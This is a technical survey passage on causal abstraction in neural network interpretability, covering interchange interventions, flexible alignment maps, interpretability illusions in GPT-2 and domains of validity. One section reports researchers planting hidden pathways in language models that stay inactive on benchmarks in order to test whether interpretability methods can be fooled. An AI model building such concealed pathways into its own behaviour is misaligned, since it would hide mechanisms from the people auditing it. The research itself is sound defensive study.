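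Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on how the network was trained. If training tends to produce short, general algorithms rather than long lists of special cases, as some of the research they cite suggests, then it is unlikely to produce a twin with a switch for one input, and an algorithm that accounts for the tested inputs is more likely to apply to the rest. They also require the alignment map to match the high-level variables to parts that are native to how the network works, since otherwise there is little reason to expect a new input to put the right value in the right place. Linear maps are one attempt to meet this requirement, on the reasoning that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. But Sutter and colleagues found parasite features with linear maps, so linearity alone does not guarantee that the requirement is met.

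## Flexible alignment maps and the test of unseen names

The alignment maps so far have either selected single neurons or rotated a layer's activations. A network might store a variable in a curved form that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to allow any invertible function as a map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing every such function makes the definition nearly trivial: under mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

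### A map for any algorithm

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs in order, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains full information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
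4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The fifth assumption excludes cases like the chain in the five-variable puzzle, which gives the wrong output for (1,0) even without an intervention. The theorem therefore concerns algorithms that get every output right but may misdescribe the network's internal steps.

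The first conjunction network, with hidden neurons $H_1$ and $H_2$, satisfies all five assumptions, so we can build such a map by hand. Take a deliberately odd algorithm with one internal variable $V$, which records whether the two inputs differ. The algorithm outputs True if the first input is True and $V$ is False. This gives the right answer on all four inputs, although the network never computes whether its inputs differ. The map works as follows:

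1. Number the inputs: (False, False) is 1, (False, True) is 2, (True, False) is 3 and (True, True) is 4.
2. Let the map send the network's activations on input $n$ to the point $(n, n)$, and assign $V$ to the first coordinate.
3. A swap now produces the point (source number, base number). With source (False, False) and base (True, False), that point is (1, 3).
4. No ordinary run produces (1, 3), so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm's answer after this swap is True, because the base's first input is True and the source's two inputs are the same. We therefore pick activations that make the network output True, such as $H_1 = H_2 = 1$.
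5. Do the same for the other 11 points where source and base differ, using different activations each time. Where source and base are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network is already right.

IIA is 100% over all 16 pairs. In the example, the network outputs True after the swap, although it outputs False on both the source and the base.

The general proof uses the same trick. A list of inputs, even an infinite one, is smaller than the set of real numbers, so a single coordinate can hold a different number for every input. After a swap, the swapped coordinate identifies the source and a spare coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activations produce that answer. Because a network's output changes continuously, infinitely many nearby activations produce it too, so there are enough for every pair of base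 and source inputs. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

Such a map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. For 1,000 inputs it has 999,000 entries for ordered pairs of different inputs, and the network contributes only the last step, from activations to an answer. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting" because building the map requires perfect information about the activations and the network. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

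### What learned maps can fit

To test how much this matters in practice, they fitted three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search chooses which of them carry each variable. The linear map is the rotation that DAS usually learns. The nonlinear map is a reversible network, in which each layer has an exact inverse. Adding layers or making them wider makes this map more flexible.

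The first task was hierarchical equality, tested on a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps reproduced the earlier DAS pattern, in which the two-equalities algorithm fits the first layer well and the third layer badly. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The decline with depth under linear maps therefore shows that a rotation can no longer isolate the two equalities in the later layers, not that those layers lack them.

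They also fitted maps to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the task. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the networks trained, simpler maps reached a similar IIA.

The algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, although the theorem says that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the nonlinear map could memorise a small set of examples but not a large one. When fitted on 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on them, but when fitted on 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55% on them. The second assumption did not seem to be the problem, since they found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000. But training had pushed some inputs very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed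 on both equalities were about 45 times closer than the closest inputs that did not, compared with a factor of about two for the raw inputs. A map that needs the exact first object therefore has to rely on very small differences in activations.

The second task was IOI, with models from Pythia, a suite of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The algorithm uses its only internal variable to record whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the other name. Each map therefore had to transfer a single yes-or-no fact from source to base, and the answer was a choice between two names.

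Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training.

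A network can fail a task and still match an algorithm that solves it, because the proof needs the fifth assumption only for runs in which the swap changes nothing, such as when an input is its own source. In a set of 1,000 prompts, an input is its own source in 1,000 of the 1,000,000 possible pairs, so a network that answered every prompt wrongly could still have an IIA of 99.9%. An easy check is to compare IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy. An IIA well above the accuracy suggests that some of the answers come from the map.

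### Names the map has never seen

The fitting and test data in these IOI experiments had no sentences in common but used the same names. A map could therefore have learned something specific to each name and still passed the test. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, at layer 12, using entirely different names for fitting and testing.

| Network and map | Same names in both sets | Different names |
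|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nonlinear map | 100% | No alignment found |
| Fully trained, nonlinear map | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| Fully trained, linear map | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

The main text of the paper, however, mentions the experiment only as a failure, in which the learned map does not generalise to new names and IIA on the test set is low. This is true of the random network, but the appendix reports that the nonlinear map transferred perfectly for the trained network. The main text therefore suggests that flexible maps are useless on new names, while the full result suggests that new names can reveal whether a flexible map has found something in the network.

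The reason is probably that the map has to compute more when the network is random. A random network's activations still identify every name in the prompt, but the network hasn't computed which name is repeated. The map can do this by learning what each name in the fitting data looks like after passing through the random weights, but that doesn't help with a new name, which has its own arbitrary vector. By layer 12, a trained network has apparently already compared the names and stored the result in a form that doesn't depend much on which names they were.

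The fitting distribution contained none of the new names, so the transfer is evidence about the network beyond the high score on the old names. It supports the idea that the network is approximately symmetric between names, at least for this variable in this layer, which would let a score on one set of names carry over to another.

New names change the inputs only slightly, though. The prompts came from the same dataset and the repeated name was still the most recent one, so the transfer doesn't show whether the map had found repetition or recency. We also don't know what would happen with three names, a different word order or a longer story. The experiment covers only one model and one layer, and the main results varied between training runs. When the researchers tried five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, they could not find an alignment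 for one that had learned the task. They attribute this to poor training of the map.

Testing on unseen inputs also doesn't always reveal when the map, rather than the network, is computing the answer. In hierarchical equality the objects are vectors of random real numbers, so practically every object in the test set was new to the map, yet the random network still scored over 80%. Comparing two vectors of numbers is a general operation that a flexible map can learn from examples, whereas the vectors that a random model assigns to names have no pattern to learn. The relevant evidence is therefore the gap between the trained network and a random one on the same unseen inputs. That gap was large for IOI with new names, but it was less than 20 points for hierarchical equality, and a better map might have closed it.

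### Several algorithms for one network

Even a map that reflects real structure in a network may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) compared two ways of explaining a network: finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, or starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for activations that match it. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces of it.

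Sutter and colleagues provide a case in which the right answer is known. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each state whether a certain pair of objects match. Two algorithms for the same task are

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \wedge (a \vee c).$$

The first algorithm has internal variables for "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$", and the second has them for "$b$" and "$a$ or $c$". Using the training method that penalises disagreement after swaps, they trained one network to follow the first algorithm in its second layer and another to follow the second algorithm. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had a near-perfect IIA in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm fitted about as well as the one they had trained the network to use.

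The choice between these two algorithms matters once the network starts to make mistakes. They are logically equivalent, so if the network always follows one of them, both predict the same output on every input. That would be enough for a pragmatic position that Méloux and colleagues mention, on which an explanation only has to predict behaviour or allow people to control it. But suppose that all three pairs match, and an unusual input makes the network miss the match $b$ in one of the places where it uses $b$. Under the first algorithm, $b$ enters two calculations, so the other one can still make the output True, whereas under the second, $b$ enters only once and the output becomes False. Someone who had accepted the wrong algorithm because of a perfect IIA would predict the wrong output.

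### How much flexibility to allow

A more flexible map gives a higher IIA, but that IIA is weaker evidence about the network. Researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. Proposed remedies included measuring how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and penalising it for the length of its description. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved, and they offer no general rule for alignment maps either. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variables linearly. Their results incline them to think so for IOI, because linear maps followed the model's accuracy, but they say they can't formally justify the inference. Linear maps also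 sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

Philosophers know a version of the theorem from the debate over what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, then almost any system carries out almost any computation, and such arguments convinced many that an account of computation needs stricter criteria. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps, and that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores the first equality and the final answer, but not the second equality. An invertible relabelling recovers the second equality from the two stored values, so the circuit counts as implementing the natural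 algorithm if we allow that relabelling. But changing the first equality while leaving the second alone then requires changing the rules for both stored values together. They ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there was a clear example in small recurrent networks. Restricting maps to linear ones has little downside in language models if that remains true, but otherwise it will make researchers miss variables that the network uses.

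Other proposals limit something besides the map's complexity. The presentation *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests taking candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as rules of sound change or dependencies between words. This reduces the number of hypotheses to test, but the theorem applies to plausible algorithms too, so an unrestricted map would still fit all of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from a given abstraction and division of the network's variables into blocks, and works out which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve any abstraction with those blocks. A researcher could use this to identify harmless differences between maps, but would first need an abstraction established by other means.

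Even a small increase in flexibility can cause trouble. In their 2026 work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues used maps that first rotate the activations and then apply a free linear transformation to only two of the coordinates. They tested these maps on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, looking for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible maps could produce this effect reliably, including on held-out sums, while rotations alone could not.

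They then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. If the model used this subspace to carry, its addition should have suffered, but accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally rely on the subspace, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else in a nonlinear form. Testing on held-out sums had not revealed the problem because the swaps had the same effect on new sums as on old ones, which could happen even if the model did not normally use the subspace.

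## Swaps that put the network in states no ordinary input produces

Every swap combines activations from two inputs, and even if both inputs are ordinary, no single input may produce that combination. In the first conjunction network, for example, a swap could set the hidden neurons to 0.45 and 0.50, a pair that none of the four inputs produces. This lowered the IIA of a reasonable alignment map. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such states can also make a wrong alignment map look right.

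### Two useless directions that work together

Take a layer with two activations, $a$ and $d$. The value of $a$ is 1 when some concept is present in the input and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network reads $a$. The output does depend on $d$, but $d$ is 0 on every input in the data. Swapping $a$ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping $d$ alone has no effect because its value is always the same. A swap along the diagonal between them does have an effect. Let the base be $(1, 0)$ and the source $(-1, 0)$:

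1. The source's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.
2. The base keeps its component along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)$, which is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.
3. The sum is $(0, -1)$.

Now $d$ is −1, which never happens on the data, and later layers respond to it. If we exchange base and source, $d$ becomes 1. So the output changes according to the source's concept, as it would if the network represented that concept along the diagonal direction.

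Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant if swaps between inputs from a chosen distribution almost never change the output, but setting it to some other value would. Whether a direction is disconnected depends only on the network, whereas a direction can be dormant on one set of inputs and active on another. They prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one gives the largest effect, so a method that searches for large effects, such as DAS, may find that mixture.

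Their toy network turns this into a perfect score. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The obvious account is that $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. Copying $h_3$ from a source with input $x'$ gives the output $x'$, as this account predicts. A swap along the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ sets $h_2$ to $(x'-x)/2$, so the output is $(x'-x)+x$, which is also $x'$. Both alignment maps therefore pass on every pair of inputs.

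### When the dormant direction wakes up

Suppose that new inputs also contain a second quantity, $z$, which was always 0 in the fitting data. The algorithm should still treat $x$ as one variable, so a swap of $x$ should leave the base's $z$ in place. Whether it does depends on how $z$ enters the hidden layer:

| Hidden values | Correct output after the swap | Swap $h_3$ | Swap along $h_1 + h_2$ |
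|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, 0, x)$ | $x'$ | $x'$ | $x'$ |
| $(x, z, x)$ | $x' + 2z$ | $x' + 2z$ | $x' + z + z'$ |
| $(x - z,\; z,\; x + z)$ | $x' + 3z$ | $x' + 2z + z'$ | $x' + 3z$ |

If $z$ affects only $h_2$, the swap along $h_1 + h_2$ also transfers some of the source's $z$, and the output is wrong by $z' - z$. For example, suppose $x$ is 1 or −1 and $z$ is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common, and the answer is whether the output is positive. IIA along $h_1 + h_2$ then drops from 100% to 75%, while IIA along $h_3$ stays at 100%. Swapping along $h_1 + h_2$ would also fail if $h_2$ stayed at zero but $h_1$ stopped matching $h_3$, because the swap would transfer whatever $h_1$ contained.

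But if $z$ affects all three values as in the last row, $h_1 + h_2$ is the correct direction and $h_3$ mixes in the source's $z$. The original inputs give no reason to prefer either. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry in an appendix, where they rotate the hidden layer so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal and the other two become disconnected and dormant. They reply that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which do different jobs. So their diagnosis of an illusion depends partly on the assumption that those components are the right units.

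### The experiments in GPT-2

The main experiment uses the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that had seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task, lies between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search this MLP for a single direction carrying the repeated name's position. They ran a second search in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The test prompts had names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training.

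One measure was how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction eliminates the preference, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the swap. Another measure was how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
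| All MLP activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, although it should not have mattered if the network used the rest to carry the position. Replacing all the activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part that does not affect the name-copying heads made little difference. Similarly, for 100-dimensional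 subspaces of the MLP, the reduction in preference for the right name fell from 62% to 17% once the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

They also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the direction must depend on the MLP's place in the network. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons will reflect the information as it passes, and some combination of them will be able to write to the direction that the later component reads.

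A second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, DAS looked for a direction that would make the model answer a question about one fact with the answer to the other, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. It often found one, but the effect again vanished without the disconnected part. The researchers showed that such swaps are closely related to a known method of editing facts with a small change to an MLP's weights. This may explain why the method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

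### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects sound explanations. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ is a good direction in the toy network. But part of it is disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap using that vector has only 20% of the original effect. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

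The figure depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before the swap, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it does the opposite, because the rescaled vector transfers $x$ in full and $h_3$ keeps 100% of its effect. However, $h_1 + h_2$ also keeps 100% after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the sound direction, $h_3$. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones either way, because the toy network has a single output and so every direction has the same remaining part apart from its length.

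The general objection still holds after the correction. Activations usually vary in disconnected directions as well as in ones that matter, so a direction the network uses may have a disconnected part. Comparing a direction with a swap of the whole layer isn't decisive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in the toy network the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire hidden layer. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues endorse has a larger effect than replacing the entire stream.

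For the MLP in layer 8, however, several kinds of evidence agree, and the random-weights result does not depend on how one splits the direction. The real MLP could still contain two subspaces that carry the position and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in many layers, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiments never produced a convincing false explanation. In the IOI experiment, an IIA of 4.2% would normally count as a failure to find anything. They warn that the preference measure can show a large reduction when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 27 to 1, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to about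 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though it rarely changes the answer.

A low IIA also does not show that a component is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to individual attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two that they, like Wang and colleagues, identify as important for the name's position. The answer changed only when several heads changed together. So the MLP direction could matter as one of several contributions, but the experiment is not an example of a wrong alignment map getting a high IIA.

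The factual-recall swaps often succeeded, but Wu and colleagues raise a stronger objection to them. Each direction came from one pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. The swaps can therefore support only the algorithm "return the other fact's answer", and the direction would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI result, because its test prompts were new.

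### Measuring how far activations stray

Swaps almost inevitably take activations outside their ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swaps of individual coordinates always stay within the set of natural activations only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is itself natural. A disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin fails this condition, because combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, arguing that their values can then be recombined more freely.

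Grant and colleagues found that three methods used on large language models produce activations farther from natural ones than natural samples are from each other. The methods are a version of DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes them with a small number of features). This alone does not discredit the methods, since even the sound swap in the toy network produces $(x, 0, x')$, which no input gives. A departure is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, for instance because they depend only on a value's sign and the swap changes only its size. It undermines a claim about the natural mechanism if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

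Their small worked example shows how the harm may appear only on other inputs. A swap meant to turn class B into class A works only because it activates a neuron that is silent on all natural examples of both classes. That neuron also feeds a third class, C, together with a value from the context. After the swap, the network outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 but C when it is higher, so a researcher who tested only low values would miss the problem. Without the swap, the network outputs C only when the context value exceeds 1.25.

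To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues trained alignment maps to keep each swapped activation close to the average of natural activations with the same values of the high-level variables. In an artificial ten-class task, this reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. They then fitted maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, with a separate network for each group. The new maps did better than ordinary DAS on the second group. Across 30 maps, distance during fitting accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes, which suggests that a large distance can be a sign of poor transfer. But the 30 maps came from only three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the relationship.

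### Right answers through planted pathways

However, distance poorly predicts which successful swaps used the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after a swap showed whether the swap's success depended on them. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" and making verbs agree with their subjects.

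On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model, because swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway can let a small, normal-looking change alter the decision. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much activations naturally vary in each direction, but its results were inconsistent across models and tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, uses this measure to flag suspicious swaps and labels them harmful if their effect is large. This rule could miss wrong mechanisms and reject sound ones.

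Liu and Chen trained DAS on pronouns in the altered models. For the three types of planted pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their usual activity, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the pathway. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, apparently because the natural signal was easier to use, but it was higher in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share for pronouns from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

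Their own test limits every MLP neuron downstream of the swap to the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test worked well for the three types of pathway just mentioned but was unreliable for a fourth, in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that the researchers barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B showed this dependence, but without a planted pathway the researchers could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The test caught 80–94% of the successes that used planted pathways pushing individual neurons out of range,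 so the low rates for standard swaps are good evidence against such pathways. They are little evidence against pathways that use unusual combinations of normal values, because the test caught at most 2.6% of those successes.

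## Locating the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that about a fifth of the swaps fail for each input. It could also mean that there are two kinds of input and that swaps fail only between inputs of different kinds, in which case a researcher could predict which swaps will work. Li and colleagues developed a method for finding such kinds of input and predicting which kind a new input belongs to. Researchers could then state an abstraction's domain of validity, meaning the set of inputs on which it holds.

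### Groups of interchangeable inputs

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) looked for such sets in some of the earliest work with interchange interventions, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied BERT on sentence pairs that differ by one word, as in the later DAS experiment. Their algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. They ran about seven million swaps at one location in the network, covering every pair of examples, and searched for sets of examples in which every swap gave the algorithm's answer. They found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$.

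In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a harder dataset of sentences with words such as "every" and "some". They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and linked two examples if swaps between them in both directions made the network give the algorithm's answer. They then looked for the largest set in which every pair was linked. At least one swap in the set had to change the algorithm's answer, which ruled out sets where the algorithm predicted that no swap would have an effect. A BERT model that solved 88% of the task had much larger sets than an older type of network that solved 46%. Geiger and colleagues said that their account of BERT was valid only on those sets.

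A single failed swap is enough to keep an example out of such a set. Li and colleagues relax this requirement in a method with four steps:

1. Choose a task and discard the inputs that the network gets wrong.
2. Fit an alignment map for a high-level variable, for example with DAS. If IIA is well above chance but far from perfect, continue.
3. Run swaps between every two inputs in a sample, and link two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked, until any further addition would take it below 98%. Remove the largest group found and repeat if more groups are wanted. The inputs left over form a final group.
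4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either hand-written labels or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The threshold guarantees an IIA of at least about 98% inside any group that the search returns. In a group of 100 inputs, for example, at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs can lack a link, though that is enough for one input to fail with every other member. A high IIA within a group is therefore not much of a finding. It is more informative to ask how large the group is, what its members have in common, and whether swaps also succeed on new inputs that the classifier assigns to it.

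### Recovering a formula from its output

For the logic task, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the output. The site mentioned earlier, with an IIA of about 0.78, was in layer 7. The search then split the inputs into one group in which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false and another in which it was always true. Swaps usually succeeded within each group but often failed between them, as one would expect if the site carried only $o_3$.

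The split suggested making "$o_1$ and $o_2$" a separate variable, $o_4$. Using DAS, the researchers located $o_4$ almost perfectly at a later word position in layer 7 and found a weaker match in layer 5. When they repeated the procedure on the weaker match, the groups differed in $o_1$. This suggested dividing $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$, which completed the hierarchy of variables. They concluded that the network computes the formula in this form rather than as the logically equivalent "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

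But the researchers knew the formula, and one of their classifiers received the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ as inputs. On a less familiar task, someone would have to guess which property separates the groups. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features made mostly the same predictions, so the features could provide clues, but a person would still need to interpret them.

The groups also differ in how much they test. No swap should change the answer among inputs where $o_4$ is true, or among those where $o_3$ is true, which form another consistent group. If $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time, $o_4$ is false for 75% of inputs and $o_3$ is true for 50%, so the larger group is the informative one. But if $o_3$ were true for 90% of inputs, the largest consistent group would be the inputs where $o_3$ is true, and the output never varies within that group. A change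 in the sample can thus change the apparent domain even if the network and alignment map stay the same.

### Finding an answer in a list

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" According to the positional account, the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list, stores it, and uses it to retrieve the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by copying the entire activation vector at the last word position in layer 15 from the source run into the base run. If the source's question is about its third statement, the model should answer with the person in the base's third statement, whatever the base's question is.

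Among 512 prompts that the model answered correctly, only 24% of pairs had links. Prompts in the well-explained group were mainly about statements 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero), and those in the other group were mainly about statements 3 to 8. The positional account therefore works near the ends of the list and fails in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found this pattern in *Mixing Mechanisms* by plotting success against position, whereas the new method recovered it using only the links.

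To place new prompts, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the position of the relevant statement and another on sparse autoencoder features.

| Prompts included | IIA | Pairs with links |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts in the sample | Not near chance or perfect | 24% |
| Well-explained group, chosen by position | 90% | 81% |
| Well-explained group, chosen by internal features | 98% | 97% |

The share of linked pairs is lower than IIA because a link requires success in both directions. If the two directions failed independently, an IIA of 90% would mean that 81% of pairs are linked. Because internal features gave the better result, Li and colleagues infer that the model's activations encode the difference between the groups. This is plausible, but a classifier can also increase IIA by admitting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison must account for how many prompts each classifier admits.

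Of the three experiments, this one gives the best support for a domain of validity. Most swaps between prompts about different statements should change the answer, so a site with no influence would fail them. If anything, the domain is too narrow because it requires success in both directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the position copied from the source prompt and very little on the position the base prompt asked about. Copying position 0 into a prompt about statement 5 should then usually work, even if the reverse does not. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten statements, restricting both prompts to the four good positions covers 16% of ordered pairs, while restricting only the source prompt covers 40%.

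One could also replace the algorithm instead of restricting it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in the middle of a list, the positional signal spreads over neighbouring statements and the model relies more on two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism locates the statement that contains the word in the question, such as "cup". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's place in the text. They combined all three mechanisms in a causal model whose weights depend on position, and fitted it to swaps between lists of 20 statements. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares predicted and actual probabilities for the possible answers, it scored 0.95 on held-out combinations of positions. A causal model using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every answer the same probability.

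The combined model covers the middle of the list, which the positional account has to exclude. But it needs separate lexical and reflexive weights, estimated from data, for each of the 20 positions, so it has none for a twenty-first statement.

### Groups in which no answer should change

In the third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B completed prompts such as "People in Paris speak". Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that carries a city's language but not its country, continent, latitude, longitude or time zone. They used a version of DAS that rewards swaps for transferring the language and penalises them for changing the other attributes. The subspace they found had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of pairs had links. The search returned two groups of cities, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly Spanish-speaking, each with an IIA of around 98%. A classifier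 based on sparse autoencoder features predicted the groups of unseen inputs with 90% accuracy.

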